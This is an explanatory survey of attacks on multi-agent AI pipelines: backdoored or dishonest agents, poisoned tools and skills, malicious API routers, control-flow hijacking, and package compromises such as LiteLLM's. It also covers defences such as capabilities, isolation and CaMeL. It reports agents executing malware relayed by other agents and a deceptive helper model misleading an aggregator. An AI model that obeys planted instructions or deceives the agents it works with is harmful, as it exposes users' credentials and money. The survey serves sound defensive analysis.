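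The definition of success is also inconsistent. The compromised agent's output must contain a marker, a reserved word that never appears in normal answers. One version also requires the trigger to be present, which would make success impossible with the template alone. The rates of 20% to 50% must therefore come from counting only the marker. It is still unclear why LLaMA3-8B produced the marker in 20% of runs with the trigger but without the planted text, because those runs should have contained no instruction to produce it.

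A marker is also harmless, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that it does not represent every kind of damage. This makes their tests of defences hard to interpret. Restricting GPT-5-mini's agents to approved tools lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only the text it needed lowered it to 58%. Writing a marker requires no tool, so the first result is little evidence of whether the restriction would have stopped a theft.

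The routing bias is the larger difficulty. The paper describes ρ as something the attacker controls, but also says that the attacker cannot modify the router. Its appendix suggests that the attacker could instead word the request so that an ordinary router is more likely to pick the compromised agent. This is plausible, because many routers choose by keywords or similarity of meaning. But the researchers set ρ as a number in a simulated router and never tested whether wording could produce that bias in a real one, so the rise from about 20% to about 70% largely follows from the bias they assumed. If the planner chooses agents by their descriptions, a dishonest supplier might find it easier to write an attractive description of its agent.

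As evidence for their model, Arif and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between the product of the two probabilities and the measured success rate. However, they measured the second probability as the share of successes among the segments that arrived. Multiplying this by the share that arrived gives the overall success rate by definition, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed.

The formula is still useful to an operator because it separates two ways to reduce the risk. The operator can make sensitive segments less likely to reach an untrusted agent, or limit what that agent's output can cause. The experiments don't establish how large either probability would be in a real product.

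### A harmful program divided among tools

In the routing experiment, one agent held the whole planted instruction. In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead divided the harmful part among several tools.

The system has a manager agent that divides the work among sub-agents. Each sub-agent has private tools and can also use a shared set. The attacker hides fragments of a harmful program in several tools. The first time an agent calls one of these tools, the tool returns its usual answer with an unreadable fragment attached, and the agent stores both in its memory. The fragment in one of the shared tools also captures any private data that agents pass to that tool. When the task is over, the attacker collects the fragments from the agents' memories, puts them in order and runs the program.

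Zhu and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. In the first, each agent manages one table of a database. In the second, four agents with different roles (retrieval, analysis, engineering and reporting) work together. An attack counted as successful if the assembled program ran and wrote the private data, all of it invented, to a file set aside for the test.

| Model | Database tasks completed, clean → attacked | Attack success | Team tasks completed, clean → attacked | Attack success |
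|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 94% → 94% | 99% | 97% → 92% | 95% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 91% → 93% | 99% | 92% → 93% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 66% → 69% | 98% | 84% → 87% | 99% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93% → 94% | 99% | 88% → 88% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% → 95% | 100% | 96% → 95% | 97% |

The attack hardly affected the agents' ordinary work. The largest loss was five points, for Qwen3 on the team tasks, and with only 100 tasks, that loss may be due to chance.

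The success rates are less alarming given what the attack requires. The attacker has to poison several tools, write a request that leads the right agent to pass its private data to the shared tool, and then read the memories of all the agents. When the tools were poisoned but the request was ordinary, the attack almost never succeeded. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor will not be triggered accidentally, which seems right. It also means that the poisoned tools were almost useless to an attacker who could not write the request.

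The third requirement is the hardest to justify, because someone who can read every agent's memory can probably find the private data there without a backdoor. The gate in the wrapper is hard to justify for much the same reason.

With these conditions met, the rates of 95% to 100% mostly measure whether the agents follow a request to use a particular tool. They did so less reliably on a harder benchmark about tracing harmful database operations, where attacks succeeded 51% to 77% of the time. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the models struggling with the main task and so never reaching the part that triggered the attack. The ranking of the models does not fit this explanation well, because Gemini-2.5-Pro completed the most tasks under attack (61%) but had the lowest attack success, while Qwen3 completed 46% and had the highest.

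The attack hides the complete program from a reviewer who examines one tool at a time. But each poisoned tool contains code that attaches unreadable text to its answers, which a careful reviewer should question. Zhu and colleagues explored only the star layout and did not explore defences.

### One dishonest agent in a group

An agent can also do harm without a trigger, by giving bad answers that other agents rely on. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, measured this in a mixture of agents, where several models draft answers and a final model, the aggregator, combines them. They used six drafting models in two layers of three. The second layer reads the first layer's drafts, and the aggregator reads the second layer's.

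One test used 500 difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passages, so it had to rely on the helpers. The researchers gave each honest helper the correct answer and told it to argue for that answer without stating it outright. The dishonest helper argued for a wrong answer and against the right one.

| What the helpers could read | Aggregator | Accuracy, all helpers honest | Accuracy, one dishonest helper |
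|---|---|---|---|
| A different part of the passage each | Mixtral-8x22B | 92.8% | 44.3% |
| The whole passage | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| The whole passage | Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| The whole passage | Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 91.8% |

The first row is the paper's headline result and, according to Wolf and colleagues, the most severe case they observed. Mixtral-8x22B answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without the passage or any helpers, so a single dishonest helper removed almost all the benefit of the other five. The damage was much smaller when every helper had the whole passage, especially with the larger aggregators.

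The furniture maker's checker has less information for catching a false input than the Mixtral aggregator had. The aggregator could compare the dishonest helper's answer with answers from two honest ones, but nothing in the invoice pipeline contradicts the extractor's account number.

The position of the dishonest helpers mattered too. With Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator, three in the first layer reduced accuracy to 23.2%, while three in the second layer, closer to the final answer, reduced it only to 64.2%. The second-layer helpers read honest drafts first, which seems to have made their arguments less effective. When the researchers had them ignore those drafts, being close to the aggregator made the deception stronger.

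In another test, the group answered 805 general questions, and a judge model compared its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of these comparisons on its own and 49.2% with honest helpers. Making the largest helper, Llama-3.1-405B, dishonest reduced the win rate to 37.9%. The same change lowered the win rate by 7.0 points when Llama-3.1-8B took that helper's place and by 4.5 points when Mixtral-8x22B did. Unlike in the reading test, larger aggregators were no more robust, so buying a better final model is not a dependable remedy.

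In the test with the divided passage, removing the dishonest helper raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, even though the aggregator lost that helper's part of the text. This suggests that an operator who suspects one of several redundant modules should switch it off before investigating.

Wolf and colleagues also tried to remove the bad answers automatically. Their best method sorts the second layer's answers into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. It raised accuracy in the worst reading case from 44% to 82% and restored the win rate on general questions to 50.2%. Like the vote among three extractors, the method depends on an honest majority.

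### Faulty agents in different team structures

Whether a team of agents detects a bad answer depends partly on which agents communicate with each other. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of these communication patterns in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams wrote code, solved mathematical problems, translated sentences and judged texts.

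| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average fall in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, who may confer | 5.5 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which receives several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. This is plausible and fits the results for the mixture of agents, but there is little evidence for the ranking. Each structure had only two systems. One linear system and one flat system could only write code, so the linear and flat results on the other three tasks each come from a single system. The paper's conclusion also gives different figures for hierarchies, a fall of 12.1% with one way of making an agent faulty and 9.2% with the other. If those figures and the figure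 for flat teams are right, hierarchies have no clear advantage over flat teams.

The drop in scores also varied widely by task, averaging 22.6 points for code but only 4.7 for translation. A translation with one poor word may still be acceptable, but a single wrong line can make a program fail, and payments are more like code in this respect.

Mistakes that looked correct did the most damage. In the coding tests, logic errors lowered scores more than syntax errors, which other agents noticed and had corrected. Some obvious errors improved the final result, because the agents that fixed them also found older mistakes. An altered account number has the right form, so it would not prompt this kind of check. In all six systems, a reassuring comment in the code could also lead the agents to accept a program that was still wrong.

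Faults in agents that assign work did more harm than faults in agents that carry it out. In one system, the score for code was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. In another, it was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent following them was. The differences are small, but by that measure the furniture maker has more reason to worry about its planner than about any single specialist.

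Extra checking recovered most of the performance lost to a faulty agent. One linear team's coding score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 with the faulty agent, then recovered to 75.0 when the researchers told the agents to challenge one another and added an inspector that corrected every message. But the researchers designed the inspector to be honest, and an operator would have to find one it could trust.

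### Commands from another agent

Modules send each other commands as well as answers, and the receiving module might not check where a command came from. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for when one component accepts another's output without checking it independently. The paper lists 41 risk patterns and gives test results from four models for most of them.

These tests, run between 20 August and 10 September 2025, used single models that only exchanged text, with all tools switched off. To imitate a module that reads images or transcribes speech, Schwarz gave the model text that such a module might have produced. This can show how a model interprets text from another source, but no second module was running.

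Schwarz marks some scenarios as theoretical, with "no empirical benchmark in this work". These include an agent that gains privileges through the software that coordinates it, and harm that requires several components to act together. They are the scenarios closest to a real pipeline, so the paper is better evidence about models than about pipelines.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) ran two agents together. The first agent searched documents and answered the user's questions. The second had command-line access, and its only job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. The attacker hid a command in one of the documents. If the attack worked, the first agent passed the command on, and the second installed malware on a test machine.

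Lupinacci and colleagues tested 18 models, and all of them ran the malware when another agent told them to. Seventeen ran it when an attacker gave the command directly to a single agent, and 15 did when a single agent found the command in a document. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and will carry out requests from them that they refuse from a person.

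The 100% figure is the share of models found vulnerable, not the success rate per attempt. The researchers tried up to six versions of the malicious prompt on each model, up to three times each, and called the model vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that ran the malware one time in ten would have an 85% chance of being called vulnerable over 18 independent attempts.

The conclusion about trust also depends on only three models, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, because the other 15 had already run the malware in both other tests. All three refused the command when they found it in a document but ran it when it came through another agent. Llama 4 had also refused it when the attacker asked directly. The pattern is real, but the sender was not the only difference, because the second agent received the command without the persuasive text around it and had the role of executing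 instructions. A fairer test of trust would give the same agent the same bare command from a person.

The result may matter more to an operator than the cause. Dividing the work removed context that might have helped the second agent detect the attack. The furniture maker's executor also lacks that context, but it can only fill in payment orders, so a similar attack could misdirect money but not install a program.

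A hostile document can also affect the choice of the next agent, which researchers call control-flow hijacking. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tests this attack on several existing multi-agent frameworks. One agent reads a hostile web page or file and reports on it. The report causes the orchestrator, the component that decides what happens next, to call another agent that can run code. With GPT-4o, the systems ran malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials of web-based attacks, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran malicious code in every trial.

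These attacks could succeed even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection or refused harmful requests. This is stronger evidence that danger can arise between modules than the result of Lupinacci and colleagues, because the percentages are shares of trials and the orchestrators came from existing frameworks. In the invoice pipeline, a dishonest extractor could try a similar attack by writing text into its record to make the planner call the executor before the checker. The executor would then reject the record because it lacked the checker's approval.

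## Measurements and incidents in deployed systems

The API router in the invoice pipeline has to decrypt every message it forwards, because encryption protects only the connections on either side of it. A malicious router could change the account number in the record the planner passes on, or turn the checker's rejection into an approval. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, an agent cannot tell from the outside whether a router has returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

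In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured how many routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

### Tests of 428 API routers

Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, summarizes the procedure. For each router, the researchers opened an account and ran a coding agent through it in a closed test environment, on tasks that required running commands, installing packages and editing files. They executed every tool call (a model's request to run a command or use a tool) that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, changed files and unusual processes. They also sent canary credentials through the routers. These are working keys that belong to the researchers and have no legitimate use,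 so any use of one means somebody copied it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a tool call into an attacker's command or package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only when a trigger was present | 0 | 2 |
| Led to the use of a planted key for Amazon's cloud service | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the emptying of a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. One of the two routers with a trigger behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a buyer who tested it with ten would have found nothing wrong. The other altered tool calls only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user, and only in projects written in either of two programming languages.

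These counts are probably too low. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests did not activate, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The credential count also includes only keys that somebody later used, so it would miss a router that stored a key for future use. However, some of the 428 routers may not have been malicious. Routers often forward traffic to other routers, and the client chooses only the first in the chain, so the theft may have occurred at a later one.

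The table doesn't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. If each group were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of routers that inject code would be 0.1% to 18% for paid routers and 0.9% to 3.9% for free ones. The absence of credential theft among the 28 paid routers is also weak evidence that they are safer. Even if one paid router in ten stole credentials, a random sample of 28 would have a 5% chance of including none that did.

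### A leaked key and a set of decoys

A router with an honest owner can also expose its customers. Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with router operators. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and their traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Crosley, the researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

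In a second study, the researchers set up poorly secured router servers as decoys, at 20 domain names and 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Other people then built them into working chains of routers, and real customers' traffic began passing through them. The decoys served about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, Codex was running commands without asking for approval, so a criminal running the decoys could have run programs on the customers' computers.

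That is 91% of the sessions, but it is not an estimate for Codex users in general, because people whose traffic ends up in a chain of cheap relays may well take more risks than others. The study does show that such chains exist, that people use them for real work, and that the person at the end of one may be someone none of its users know.

### Three defences on the client's side

The researchers built their own malicious router for testing and sent 1,000 requests per attack type through each of four agent programs, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four checked whether a response was the one the provider had sent. At least 99.6% of the altered tool calls arrived in a valid form, but the attack's success rate could be lower because a permission prompt or a restricted environment could still stop the command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software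 Development?* (2026) examines what coding agents execute after such tampering.

Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that a client can install without the provider's help. Crosley reports the results as follows.

| Defence | Altered command | Substituted package | Attack that waits for a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate, which blocks downloads and installations from outside approved lists | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
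| Anomaly screening, which scores each tool call for suspicious features | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log of requests and responses that nobody can edit afterwards | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | None |

All these figures come from synthetic commands that the researchers' own scripts generated. The policy gate's perfect score also depends on attackers not knowing about it. When simulated attackers knew the gate's rules and worked within them, every attack got through. The researchers recommend the gate as a coarse filter, which seems reasonable because it adds little overhead and its false alarms all came from harmless installers on mirror sites that were missing from the approved list.

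Anomaly screening looks less useful when attacks are rare. If a router altered one tool call in 10,000, screening would raise about 670 false alarms for each real attack, and would miss one in nine attacks of even the easiest kind to detect. With the threshold set to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the substituted packages.

The log helps an operator find out afterwards which sessions passed through a bad router, but it does not prevent anything. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes. If the furniture maker's pipeline makes ten model calls per invoice, a month of logs would take up less than 4 megabytes.

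None of the three would protect the timber payment. The gate and the screening check for dangerous commands, but an altered account number looks like any other value in a normal record. The list of confirmed accounts would still work if the company's own program checked the account number against it after the message left the router. A signature from the provider would let a client verify the response itself, but Liu and colleagues found no major provider that offers one for tool calls.

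### What the sample implies for mainstream routers

The 428 routers came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built on two open-source templates. The study excluded enterprise and invitation-only services, so it doesn't estimate how often a service such as OpenRouter or Amazon Bedrock misbehaves. The rate there is probably much lower than 2%, although this is a guess, because well-known companies have reputations to protect and sign contracts that customers can enforce.

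The result about access does apply to any router that forwards decrypted messages. Such a router could alter the messages without the agent programs noticing, whoever owns it. An operator that uses a reputable company's router relies on that company's honesty and security.

Academic researchers also use the cheaper services. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to provide access to official models without the usual regional limits. They found 187 academic papers that used a total of 17 such services. If a service substitutes a different model for the one requested, the results in those papers may be wrong even if nothing was stolen.

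### Audits of skill registries

Agent skills have a newer supply chain than routers. An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as reading a type of spreadsheet. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers. The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills it found there in February 2026 and classed 341 of them, or 12%, as malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of the 341 used a fake prerequisite to install a program that steals credentials from Apple computers.

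Nearly all the malicious skills therefore belonged to one campaign. A single group can upload hundreds of skills under different names, so finding that 12% of skills were malicious does not mean that 12% of skill authors were.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi (2026) had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the total had fallen to just under 8%. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners. The share of uploads that are malicious is a poor guide to the danger for users, since most people install popular skills and some malicious ones may have had no users.

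Other companies published different percentages for the same period. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of OpenClaw skills from the first few weeks carried malicious payloads. Snyk (2026) put the share of skills with a critical security flaw at 13%. That is close to Koi's figure, but it measures something different, because a skill can have a critical flaw without being malicious.

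In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed the dependencies of 1.43 million public skills, a number that had grown ninefold in three months. Their program reads a skill's description, instructions and scripts, lists the other skills, software packages and outside services the skill relies on, and then does the same for each of those. On hand-labelled examples, it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false dependencies.

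About 9% of the skills used another skill, 15% used a software package and 22% used an outside service. Few declared their dependencies or version in a form that a computer could check, and 59% shared their name with at least one other skill, so it was hard even to tell which skill another one referred to.

A person who read only the skill itself would have missed most of the risk. Between 60% and 78% of the security-relevant links to other skills were indirect, meaning they came through something the skill relied on. Among links to potentially vulnerable MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to a model, 93% were indirect. That figure describes how often such a reader would overlook one of these servers, not how many MCP servers are vulnerable or malicious.

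A malicious MCP server has less access than a malicious router. Crosley reports that, according to Liu and colleagues, a server receives the tool calls addressed to it and can forge the results, while a router can read every tool call and the whole conversation around it. Forged results could be enough to divert the timber payment if the furniture maker kept its list of confirmed accounts on such a server.

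The five groups counted different things, so nobody should compare their percentages directly.

| Source | What it counted | Would an honest mistake count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Routers that rewrote a tool call into an attacker's command or package during a live test | No | 9 of 428 |
| Koi | Skills classed as malicious, nearly all of which installed a credential stealer | No | 341 of 2,857 |
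| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Skills with a malicious payload | No | About 17% |
| Snyk | Skills with a critical security flaw | Yes | 13% |
| Jia and colleagues | Security-relevant skills, packages and services among a skill's dependencies | Yes | 60–78% of such skills reached only indirectly |

Liu and colleagues used the strictest test, since they observed the tampering themselves. None of the definitions in the table covers a component that gives wrong answers without running a harmful command, so an extractor that altered account numbers would have passed most of these audits.

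### The LiteLLM packages of March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source router software that many companies run on their own computers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a program in these versions that searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. The program had the same access as the process that installed or started the package. On a router, this usually includes the keys for every model provider the company uses.

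LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a compromised security scanner that it used in its release process. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to upload packages to PyPI without going through that process. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead describes the method as dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because it has the same name as a private one. LiteLLM's explanation seems more reliable because its staff could examine the accounts and logs, though the investigation was still under way when they published it.

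The attacker's own mistake exposed the attack. The security company Integrity360 reports that the second version started copies of itself without limit and crashed a computer at the firm FutureSearch, whose staff then investigated. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that after the firm raised the alarm, hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion of the problem, and somebody using the project owner's account closed it as "not planned".

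LiteLLM says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 GMT, but NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says that PyPI didn't block them until 13:38, about three hours after the upload. The longer period is more plausible because, by Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had passed. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to assume a possible infection, which suggests that the danger continued after 11:19.

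LiteLLM describes who was at risk but does not estimate how many people the attack affected. Companies that had pinned their LiteLLM version were safe, as were users of the official prebuilt server image. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install it as a dependency. In a follow-up, LiteLLM's maintainers reported that a check of the previous 20 versions had found no sign of tampering.

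A company that runs its own router avoids third-party routers but has to keep the software up to date. On 1 October 2026, the database of known flaws in Python packages gained eleven entries about LiteLLM, most of them for flaws that had been public since June. The flaw that Crosley considers most important let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address of the user's choice. LiteLLM had released a fix in August.

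### The skills.sh clones of July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attack through skills.sh, a public registry of skills run by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them there under a nearly identical name. The copies were harmless when they appeared on 5 July. By 11 July, when the attacker added malicious instructions, the copies had thousands of installs and were on the registry's list of trending skills.

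The malicious text was a set of installation instructions that told the agent to download and run a program, describing this as the only supported way to install Paperclip. The program then searched for up to 127 files that commonly hold passwords and keys, and sent their contents to the attacker. It had the agent's access to the user's files and command line because, as Unit 42 explains, a skill has the same authority as the agent that loads it.

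A person who read the main skill files would have found descriptions of legitimate tasks, because the malicious instruction was in a separate setup document that the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several other skills in the family contained no malicious instruction but directed the agent to the skill that led to this document. This real attack used the kind of hidden dependency that Jia and colleagues measured.

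The same attacker also published two packages containing the credential stealer on PyPI. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second in under one, whereas the skills remained available for 22 days after they became malicious. Researchers have scanned PyPI for malicious code for years, and a program that reads password files is easy to recognise. English instructions for an agent to follow a setup procedure are much harder to distinguish from honest documentation. Even after researchers discovered the two packages, PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July.

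Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August by running a large batch of skills in a contained environment and watching what they did. Vercel and GitHub, which hosted the files, removed them within 12 hours of the report.

By then, the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* stresses, as Zenity Labs does, that this is not the number of victims. The total combines installs of several skills, and individual skills had counters of nearly 300,000. If most people installed the whole family together, 1.7 million skill installs would amount to perhaps 300,000 installations of the family. Repeated installs by automated systems would lower the number of people further, and the program ran only if an agent followed one of the malicious routes. The true number of victims could be in the hundreds or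 tens of thousands.

Removing a skill from the registry also leaves copies elsewhere. Jia and colleagues found copies of a different skill, already known to be malicious, in another project's repository. Users often copy skills into their own projects with no record of origin or version, so a warning from the registry may never reach those users.

### Memory plug-ins, frameworks and guards

Attackers have also reached other kinds of module. A memory plug-in reads an agent's past work and writes notes for its future work, so a malicious one could plant false information that takes effect months later. OSV's *MAL-2026-4780* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, describes a simpler attack, in which a memory plug-in set the agent to run a script after tool calls and whenever the user entered a prompt. The script read the agent's API key from a settings file and sent it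 out. Amazon's scanning service reported the package in May 2026.

In June, an attacker took control of 143 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building agents. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* traces the attack to the account of a former contributor whose access nobody had revoked. The attacker added one new dependency to each package without changing the framework's own code. The attacker had published a harmless version of that dependency the day before, then updated it to steal cryptocurrency and allow remote control of the computer. As on skills.sh, a check of the first version would have found nothing.

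A larger attack on 11 May affected more than 170 packages. According to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*, these included Mistral's software for calling its models and Guardrails AI, a library that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Operators who installed the malicious version of Guardrails AI as a defence would have given the attacker access to their systems.

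In August, a self-spreading program infected more than 400 packages on npm, the public collection of JavaScript packages. It used each stolen account to publish infected versions of the account's other packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-11523* (2026) reports that it also changed projects' settings files so that it would start when a developer or an AI coding agent opened a copy, which made the agent one more way for the infection to spread.

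### Field attacks compared with the laboratory

In nearly all of these cases, the attacker used an ordinary program to get credentials or money and left the model's answers unchanged. The routers that rewrote tool calls come closest to the experiments because they changed what one module received from another, but they too used an ordinary program and did not need to influence the model.

Several features of the laboratory attacks also appear in the field. Two routers used triggers, and both the Paperclip copies and the Mastra dependency were harmless until they had passed a first inspection. The Paperclip skills also relied on the model following written instructions, as the chat-template experiments did. The Paperclip instructions led the agent to a credential stealer, whereas Fogel and colleagues used theirs to make the model give wrong answers or misuse tools it already had.

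Stealing credentials is easier than backdooring an extractor, and few criminals need the harder attack as long as the easier one works. A credential stealer works within seconds on every victim whose files it can read, and the thief can sell or use the credentials immediately. A backdoored extractor is useful only against customers who choose that extractor and process the right kind of document. Its developer must also find a way to profit, which for a redirected payment means holding a bank account that the police can trace.

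The record of incidents would look much the same, however, if planted model behaviour were fairly common. The researchers in these cases noticed a crashed computer, an unexpected network connection, or the use of a key that nobody should have been using. An extractor that changes one account number produces none of these signs. The customer would see an unpaid invoice and might blame a typing error or a hostile e-mail.

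A year without reports of planted behaviour in modules would be weak evidence that there was none. If 50 companies each used a module with a different planted behaviour, and each behaviour had a 1% chance of being discovered and reported in a given year, the probability of a year without any reports would be 0.99^50, or about 60%. For credential stealers on PyPI, which can be discovered in an hour or two, a year without reports would be strong evidence that there were none.

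Security companies also mostly find the kinds of problems they search for. Koi, Snyk and Zenity Labs all search for malicious software or unsafe instructions, and Zenity (2026) used its findings to launch a service that runs skills in a contained environment. Such services would have detected the Paperclip skills, but they seem much less likely to detect a judge that always favours one vendor, because a biased score involves no suspicious file or connection.

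Planted model behaviour is probably rarer than credential theft because it is harder to profit from, but the incidents give no useful upper limit on how often it occurs. Researchers could measure it by adapting Liu and colleagues' canary credentials, sending invoices with known account numbers through many commercial extractors and comparing every field of the results. This would detect an extractor that often makes deliberate changes, but probably not one with a rare trigger.

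## Isolation and trust boundaries between modules

The furniture maker may never find out whether its extractor has a backdoor, but it can design the pipeline so that a backdoor would do little harm. It can restrict what each module may read, which actions the module may cause, and which of its values the next module accepts. Any such design relies on some parts working correctly. Engineers call these parts the trusted computing base, and designs differ mostly in which parts they include in it.

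### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Under the principle of least privilege, every part of a system has only the permissions its job requires. The invoice pipeline follows this principle quite closely, but the extractor could redirect the timber payment through the executor.

Hardy described this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that rented out computer time gave its compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

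Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and could not specify which it was using for which file. The executor has the same defect, since it uses the company's authority on a value from the extractor.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. The user would have to hand over a token for the output file instead of its name, and would have no token for the billing file. The furniture maker could likewise create one payment token for each vendor account that an employee has confirmed, and let the executor accept only tokens. An extractor that invented an account number would have no token for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later defined the problem formally in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* and related it to information-flow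 integrity, which concerns how untrusted data influences trusted data.

### Non-interference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced non-interference, the strictest rule about influence. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can affect what the other part later sees.

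For the extractor and the bank, this means the following. Let s be any sequence of actions by the modules, and s′ the same sequence without the extractor's actions. Non-interference requires that

what the bank receives under s = what the bank receives under s′

for every possible s. A pipeline with this property would be safe from the extractor but useless, because an invoice is supposed to cause a payment. Practical designs therefore let an untrusted module have some influence and try to limit it.

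### Separate execution of apps

One way to limit a module's influence on other modules is to keep its text out of their inputs. In many assistants, a single model reads the descriptions of all installed apps together with the user's data. A ride-hailing app's description could include an instruction to overstate a competitor's fare whenever the user compares prices. *IsolateGPT* (Wu et al., 2024) gives each app its own copy of the model and its own working environment. A central hub sends the user's request to the right app, and apps can exchange messages only through the hub, in a defined format and with the user's permission.

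The researchers compared IsolateGPT with a similar assistant without isolation. They report that isolation protected against the attacks in their case studies and in an existing benchmark. IsolateGPT also kept the other assistant's functionality on requests that needed no app, one app, or several apps, whether or not the apps had to work together. It added less than 30% processing overhead for 75.73% of the queries.

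In IsolateGPT, only the apps are untrusted. The trusted computing base includes the hub, the computer that runs it and the model itself. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) cites a later system, ACE, whose developers demonstrated attacks on IsolateGPT's planning. In ACE, the planner first writes an abstract plan using only trusted information, and the system then chooses apps to carry it out.

Isolation also does not stop an app from giving false answers. The ride-hailing app can still misstate its own fare, even though it can no longer change a competitor's. The invoice pipeline has the same weakness, because its modules already run separately and the false account number passes through the normal channel between them.

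### A planner that never reads the document

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. One model plans and can trigger actions but never reads outside content. A second, quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. The planning model refers to the second model's results by name without seeing them.

Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three e-mails. The planner writes three steps: store the e-mails as A, have the quarantined model summarise A as B, and send B to the colleague. A hostile e-mail can make the summary false, but it cannot change the recipient or add a fourth step.

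CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends this pattern. Its planner writes the whole program before any model reads outside content, and an interpreter runs it and enforces limits on where each value may go. The trusted computing base includes the planner and the interpreter. The guarantee covers control flow, meaning which calls run, in what order and under what conditions.

Planning everything in advance is harder when the agent can't predict what it will find. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. The plans for using a computer averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, because the planner had to provide for pop-ups and other events it would never see.

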